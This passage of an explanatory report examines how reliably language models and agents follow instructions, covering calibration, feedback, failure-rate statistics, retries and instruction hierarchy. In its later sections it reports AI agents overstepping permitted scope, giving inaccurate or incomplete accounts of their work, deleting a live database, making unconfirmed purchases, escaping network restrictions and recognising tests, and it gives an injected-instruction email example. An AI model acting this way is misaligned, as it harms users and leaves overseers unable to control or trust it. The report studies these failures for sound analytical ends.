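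Cheng and colleagues account for this by separately measuring calibration, meaning how closely the output matches the value the user requested. They use correlations, which show whether asking for more produces more, and the average distance between the requested and actual values. The correlation can be high even when the outputs are far from the requested values. For example, a model that answers requests for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has a perfect correlation but misses by 0.2 on average.

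In one of the researchers' tests, the image generators FLUX-s and SDXL behaved much like the third imaginary model. When asked for pictures with a given percentage of colour saturation, they produced pictures covering the whole range from 0 to 100 percent, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. When asked to draw between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, FLUX-s had a correlation above 0.9 but still missed the requested number by about 3.5 objects.

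A model can also be accurate without being controllable. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it was not controllable on that task. This is possible because controllability depends on the worst of the sampled starting states, while accuracy is an average over all of them. A company whose chatbot works in 99 conversations out of 100 might be content with that average, unless the failure occurs in an important conversation.

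Reaching an output is closer to commanding it under greedy decoding on repeatable software, because a request that works once from a given opening will work again, and a user could keep a list of such requests. With sampling, a request that produced the wanted output once may produce it only 5 percent of the time, while a command must produce it on nearly every run.

Even with greedy decoding, the list of requests that produce each output might be different for every conversation. The definition requires that some request work from each starting state, but it can be a different request each time. A user who wants 50 percent formality might need to ask for 30 percent after one opening and 60 percent after another. The user could avoid searching for the right request only if calibration were good and stayed good from one opening to the next.

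### Which models and conversations the results cover

Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to the requests, measurements and starting states they chose. Their openings for the formality task were unrelated to formality. They cite earlier work which found that models need a longer exchange to succeed when the preceding text conflicts with the task, so it would probably be harder to get a formal story in a conversation already full of slang.

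All the language models tested had at most 14 billion weights and are much weaker than the leading commercial models of 2026. The larger Qwen3 models could reach more of each range, so the percentages probably understate what stronger models can do. GPT-5's high score on the original IFEval prompts suggests that a strong model can usually meet simple requirements of length and format. But IFEval tests separate instructions and does not measure whether a model can reach every value on a scale from every opening.

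### Correcting a reply over several turns

A user who gets a wrong reply can say what was wrong and ask again. Engineers call this feedback. A feedback controller compares the output with the target and uses the difference, called the error, to choose the next input. Nosrati and colleagues trace feedback's central place in control theory to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 described it as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems.

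The size of the correction matters. Suppose the target is a formality of 0.5, the first story scores 0.8, and each complaint makes the model change the next story's score by a fixed multiple of the error. The table shows the scores for three multiples.

| Change as a multiple of the error | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Fourth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
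| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With a multiple of 0.5, the score approaches the target from one side. With 1.5, it overshoots each time but still gets closer. With 2, it swings back and forth forever.

Real models also overshot, with many stories going from too formal to too informal or the other way round. This was most visible when Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B had five examples. Cheng and colleagues had expected the scores to settle on the requested value, because the automatic messages included both the target and the latest score.

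The three conversations the researchers examined, which came from Qwen3-4B with five examples, were calmer. The table gives the model's formality scores in percent.

| Requested | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Fourth reply | Fifth reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.65 | 12.27 | 25.24 | – | – | – |
| 76.19 | 64.04 | 76.31 | – | – | – |
| 96.31 | 99.72 | 99.64 | 99.62 | 99.64 | Same sentence as the second |

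In the first two, one correction was enough. To raise the score from 64 to 76, the model replaced "checked her ticket" with "presented her ticket" and had its character take a seat on the train instead of boarding it. In the third, after each complaint that the text was too formal, the model wrote another version of "Kindly proceed to the designated location", changing only the last words. Its fifth attempt repeated its second exactly. It still missed the target by about three points, well within the ten-point tolerance that the researchers used for reachability.

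*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies engineers' standard remedies for both problems to the numbers inside a model instead of to its conversations. A controller that reacts only to the current error can leave a lasting offset. For example, if a heater's power is proportional to how far the room is below 20 degrees, the heater switches off at exactly 20, so on a cold day the room settles somewhat below that. Adding up past errors removes the offset, because the correction keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. This can itself cause overshoot, which the controller reduces by also measuring how fast the error changes and easing off as the target gets near.

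A user could imitate this in words, for instance by writing "all four of your answers were too formal, so change much more this time". Cheng and colleagues' messages mentioned only the latest score, so their results don't show whether such a prompt would help. The model would also have to turn "much more" into a change of the right size, and the models often lacked that kind of calibration.

The automatic messages gave the models more help than most people could, because they included each story's formality score to a hundredth of a percent. A person without the scoring program could say only that the story was still too formal. Even so, giving examples was sometimes a better use of a user's effort than giving feedback. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached more of the range on their first reply with five examples than after five turns of feedback without examples, although feedback helped SmolLM3-3B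 more.

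## How reliable a command to a sampling model can be

A user who gets a story in the wrong tone can ask for another. Mistakes can do more harm when the model is an agent, which acts through software tools, for example by sending emails or changing a database. The user can't take back a sent email, so they need to know how likely the agent is to follow a command the first time.

### What a command is

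An instruction in a prompt works more like a sergeant's command, which a soldier may obey or disobey, than like a programmer's command, though it looks like the latter because the user types it into a computer. When a programmer enters a command, such as one that deletes a file, the computer either carries it out or rejects it with an error message.

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), separated what people do in saying something from what they bring about by saying it. A captain who says "Close the hatch" has given an order once the crew have heard and understood it. Getting the hatch closed is a further effect. If a sailor ignores the order, the captain has still given it, and the sailor has disobeyed it.

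John Searle developed Austin's theory in *Speech Acts* (1969) and later work. He classed orders and requests as directives, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something. A statement is false if it doesn't fit the world, whereas a directive is supposed to make the world change to fit the words. "Close the hatch" is therefore neither true nor false, and it doesn't entail that anyone will close the hatch.

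Neither account requires the hearer to be deterministic. Officers give orders without knowing whether human decisions are determined, and a soldier who obeys 99 orders in 100 is still under command. A user can command a sampling model in roughly the same sense. This may not count as commanding if an order needs a hearer who understands it, since people dispute whether language models understand anything. Either way, the user needs to know how often the model does what it was told, and what happens when it doesn't.

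### What people add to an order

People make orders more dependable by how they respond to them. A sailor who doesn't know which hatch the captain means can ask. A sailor who says "I'll do it after lunch" has made a promise, which Searle analysed as taking on an obligation. If he then forgets, he has to explain why, and may be punished.

Language models can ask questions too. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. For work that can run on its own, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep going. The model should stop if it is blocked, the task's scope changes a lot, or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything destructive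 or irreversible. But these instructions are also given in a prompt, so the model may fail to follow them for the same reasons it may fail to follow any other instruction.

A model can also write "I will check every invoice", but this works as a promise only while the sentence remains in its input. Shkolnikov's secret-choice experiment showed that models keep to a choice only when it is in the text. A person who forgets a promise is still bound by it, and other people can remind them.

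A model can't pay compensation or lose its job, so it has nothing at stake when it fails, and a person or company has to answer for the failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal confirmed that companies remain liable for the information their chatbots give. This liability gives companies a reason to make their chatbots more reliable.

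### Small failure rates over many actions

Suppose a company tells an agent never to email anyone outside the company, and the agent follows this rule with probability 0.999 each time it acts. If the actions are independent, the probability that it never breaks the rule in 1,000 actions is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The table gives the probability of a clean record for other rates and numbers of actions.

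| Compliance per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

To have a 99 percent chance of taking 1,000 actions without a violation, the agent must average no more than about one violation per 100,000 actions.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under difficult working conditions, notes that multiplying a task's success rate by itself gives the chance of repeated success only if the runs are independent, and often they aren't. Similarly, a compliance rate of 0.999 means one violation per 1,000 actions on average, but the chance of a clean record over 1,000 actions depends on how the violations are spread across agents. That chance would be 99.9 percent if one agent in a thousand broke the rule at every step and the others never did, but zero if every agent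 broke it exactly once.

Real agents probably fall in between. One violation may make the next more likely, as a refusal did in the earlier two-source example. Violations would then be concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs would have none.

### What a clean test shows

A company can't observe the true failure rate, only the results of its tests. If the rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible:

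$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.3 percent. (If the rate were any higher, the tests would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding no failures.)

If the failure rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of another 1,000 actions without a failure would be only 5 percent. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 actions, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

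The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A thousand clean runs of one prompt don't show how the agent handles other wordings. And if the model is more obedient when it recognises a test, its failure rate in real use could be well above 3/n. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding more signs that the model recognises tests, known as evaluation awareness, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

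### Failing by chance and misreading every time

An order can fail by chance, when the same model would carry it out on most other runs, or systematically, when the model gets it wrong on every run. Running the model again won't fix a systematic failure. For example, a manager might tell an agent to move a meeting forward two hours, meaning earlier, while the agent always takes "forward" to mean later.

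Two agents can both succeed 90 percent of the time but fail differently, like the two models in the earlier example about wordings. The first fails one try in ten on any order, and the second always misreads the same tenth of orders. The table shows how often each would succeed if the user repeated the order and either took a majority vote among the results or stopped at the first one that a perfect checker accepts.

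| Method | Failures by chance | Systematic misreading |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of three tries | 97.2% | 90% |
| Majority of nine tries | 99.9% | 90% |
| Up to three tries with a perfect checker | 99.9% | 90% |

With the second agent, the perfect checker at least shows the user which orders have failed, but the majority vote doesn't, because every try produces the same mistake.

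The user can't tell the two agents apart by running each order once, but can by running each order several times. If the user runs every order three times, the first agent gets all three runs right on about 73 percent of orders and at least one of them right on 99.9 percent. For the second agent, both figures are 90 percent. Researchers call the chance of succeeding on all of k runs pass^k and the chance of succeeding on at least one of them pass@k.

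### How consistent agents are in practice

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) did this for 507 business tasks, running each one 20 times on every model. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of tasks that each would solve in all 20 runs and the percentage that it solved in at least one.

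| Model | All 20 runs | At least one of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.9 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 84.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 17.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0 | 86.8 |

Newer and stronger models were more consistent. Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5 percent of tasks in every one of its 20 runs, the highest share. GPT-6 Astra was second with 46.9 percent, although it ranked only fifth on the average single run, solving 58.3 percent. If Astra had had a 58.3 percent chance of solving each task, it would almost never have solved one 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must have come from tasks that it nearly always solved.

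GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks in every run, 386 in some runs and 77 in none. It failed 53.7 percent of all runs, and the 77 tasks it never solved accounted for about 28 percent of those failures. The rest happened on the tasks it sometimes solved, where another run might have succeeded.

The figures for success in all 20 runs are probably a little too high. They were calculated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, instead of by counting the tasks with 20 successes. A task that an agent solved 19 times out of 20 therefore still adds 0.95^20, or about 0.36, to the total. For GPT-5.2, counting gives 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7 percent, instead of 11.8 percent.

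Estimating pass@k directly from the success rate has the opposite problem and gives figures that are too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives a formula that avoids this. With c successes in N runs, it counts the share of all groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For example, if two of five runs succeed, only one of the ten possible groups of three runs has no success, so the estimated pass@3 is 0.9. A model with a high pass@k can produce a solution, even if it often doesn't. Further training might make those solutions more frequent, but pass@k doesn't predict or limit how well the trained model will do.

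Other failures look systematic. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data-analysis task. On one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on 11 percent of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt at the 18 tasks that the benchmark labels "divert". Three attempts are too few to prove that an agent can never solve a task, but these results suggest that another retry is unlikely to help.

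Rabanser and colleagues studied whether consistency had improved over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. One set of 165 tasks involved browsing the web and handling files, and another set of 26 involved customer service for an airline. They scored consistency by averaging the following quantity over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded:

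$$(2p-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. Consistency scores stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score combined consistency with other measures, such as how well an agent coped with rewording. It rose only slightly in two years, while accuracy rose much more.

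These agents varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Rounding differences may explain part of the variation. The researchers couldn't change the temperature of the reasoning models, so those models ran at their default settings. Web pages and simulated customers may also have differed between runs. The study therefore shows how consistent the agents were under these conditions, but not how much of the variation came from sampling.

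### What constrained decoding guarantees

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to follow a fixed format. Before each token, a program works out which tokens the format allows and gives all the others a very large negative logit, so the sampler can't choose them. If a shop's software needs a refund amount with two decimal places, constrained decoding can ensure it gets one, unless the reply reaches its length limit first.

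The method guarantees the form of the reply but not its content. A refund of 500.00 fits the format as well as one of 50.00. The constraint can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04, but the format allows only "yes" and "no". Rescaling raises those two to 0.60 and 0.40, so the software always receives a valid answer, even though "unclear" was the most probable one before the constraint. Adding "unclear" to the allowed answers would solve this particular problem.

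### Retries, checkers and votes

Dong and colleagues tried having a program pick a reply that follows the instructions. This works for requirements that a program can check, such as length. For most instructions, a person or another language model has to check the reply, and either can make mistakes.

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and its checker accepts every right result but also one wrong result in ten. On each try, the checker accepts a right result with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.01. The share of accepted results that are right is

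$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.01} \approx 0.989$$

More retries can't raise this share, because each new try has the same chance of getting a wrong result past the checker. The same checker is much less useful on harder orders. If the model is right only 10 percent of the time, each try has a 10 percent chance of producing a right result that the checker accepts and a 9 percent chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so nearly half of the accepted results are wrong.

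A majority vote needs no checker, but when there are two possible answers, it helps only if the model is right more than half the time. A vote among three tries raises a success rate of 0.9 to 0.972 and lowers one of 0.4 to 0.352. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Software must also be able to compare the answers. It can count ten agents' decisions on whether to approve a refund, but there is no obvious way to count votes among ten different emails.

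Both methods work only if the software compares the results before acting on any of them. An agent can draft three emails and send the best one. But if it sends the first draft and then finds a mistake in it, retrying sends a second email without undoing the first.

### Ranking instructions by their source

An agent often receives instructions from several sources. The company that runs it might forbid it to reveal customers' addresses. A user might then ask it to summarise an email that contains the sentence "Include the customer's address in your answer." *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "instruction hierarchy" for the question of whose instruction prevails in such a conflict. Typically, the company outranks the user, and the user outranks text the agent reads during a task, such as the email.

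Developers train models to follow this ranking. One method marks each token with its source, and another trains models to ignore instructions inside data. Both change how likely the model is to obey the right source, but neither guarantees that it will.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into three stages. The model has to identify the relevant instructions, work out which are still in force, and write a reply that follows them. In the email example, a model might overlook the company's rule, or notice it but wrongly decide that the email overrides it. It might correctly decide that the rule applies and then include the address anyway.

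Tests from early 2025 found that models handled such conflicts badly. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models contradictory requirements, such as writing entirely in English and entirely in French, with one in the operator's instructions and the other in the user's message. The models didn't reliably follow the operator, even in conflicts this simple. *IHEval* (2025) found that models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction more often when it was the stricter of the two, and less often when the lower-ranked one was stricter. A user could therefore gain some advantage over the operator by writing more sternly.

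Later models may do better, because developers have since worked on the problem, but progress hasn't been steady. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. For its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026, the company tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

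That is a large improvement, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. A hundred runs without a failure would be compatible with a rate of up to 3 percent. OpenAI also ran this test itself, and the next version of the model had trouble with the same kind of limit.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

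According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to stop early, but it sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

Most orders require an assistant both to do something and to avoid doing other things, although people usually state only one of these demands. Someone who tells an assistant to book a flight to Rome by tonight also expects it not to use a stranger's credit card. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* treats such unstated limits as part of the instructions, so an agent that exceeds them disobeys even if it completes the task.

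Neither Rai nor Digital Trends attributes the model's behaviour to sampling, and OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause. The case therefore isn't evidence that randomness makes models disobey.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In the passages of OpenAI's safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Such omissions make checking the result and trying again less effective as remedies, since a user who reads that a task went smoothly has no reason to do either.

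### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce some limits whatever the model writes. A company can give an agent a database account without permission to delete anything, a payment card with a spending cap, or an email program that sends only to approved addresses. The agent might still try to delete the database, but the database would reject the request.

Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents in which such limits could have helped. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something without the user's confirmation. In each case, either the rule was only an instruction to the agent or the agent could get around it. A database account without permission to delete would have stopped the first action, and a payment system that waited for the user's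 approval would have stopped the second.

This kind of guarantee depends on the software working correctly. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models until it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Blocking all access is easier to enforce than blocking it with exceptions, but it also rules out every task that needs the internet.

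Software limits also work only for rules a program can check. A program can block refunds above $100, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund of $80. In the airline tests, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and many wrong amounts would fall below any reasonable cap.

For decisions like these, a company can have a person approve the agent's actions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable if it acted alone. Even an imperfect reviewer can greatly reduce violations. If an agent obeys a rule with probability 0.999 per action and a reviewer catches nine in ten violations, the probability rises to 0.9999, and the chance of completing 1,000 independent actions without a violation rises from 37 to 90 percent.
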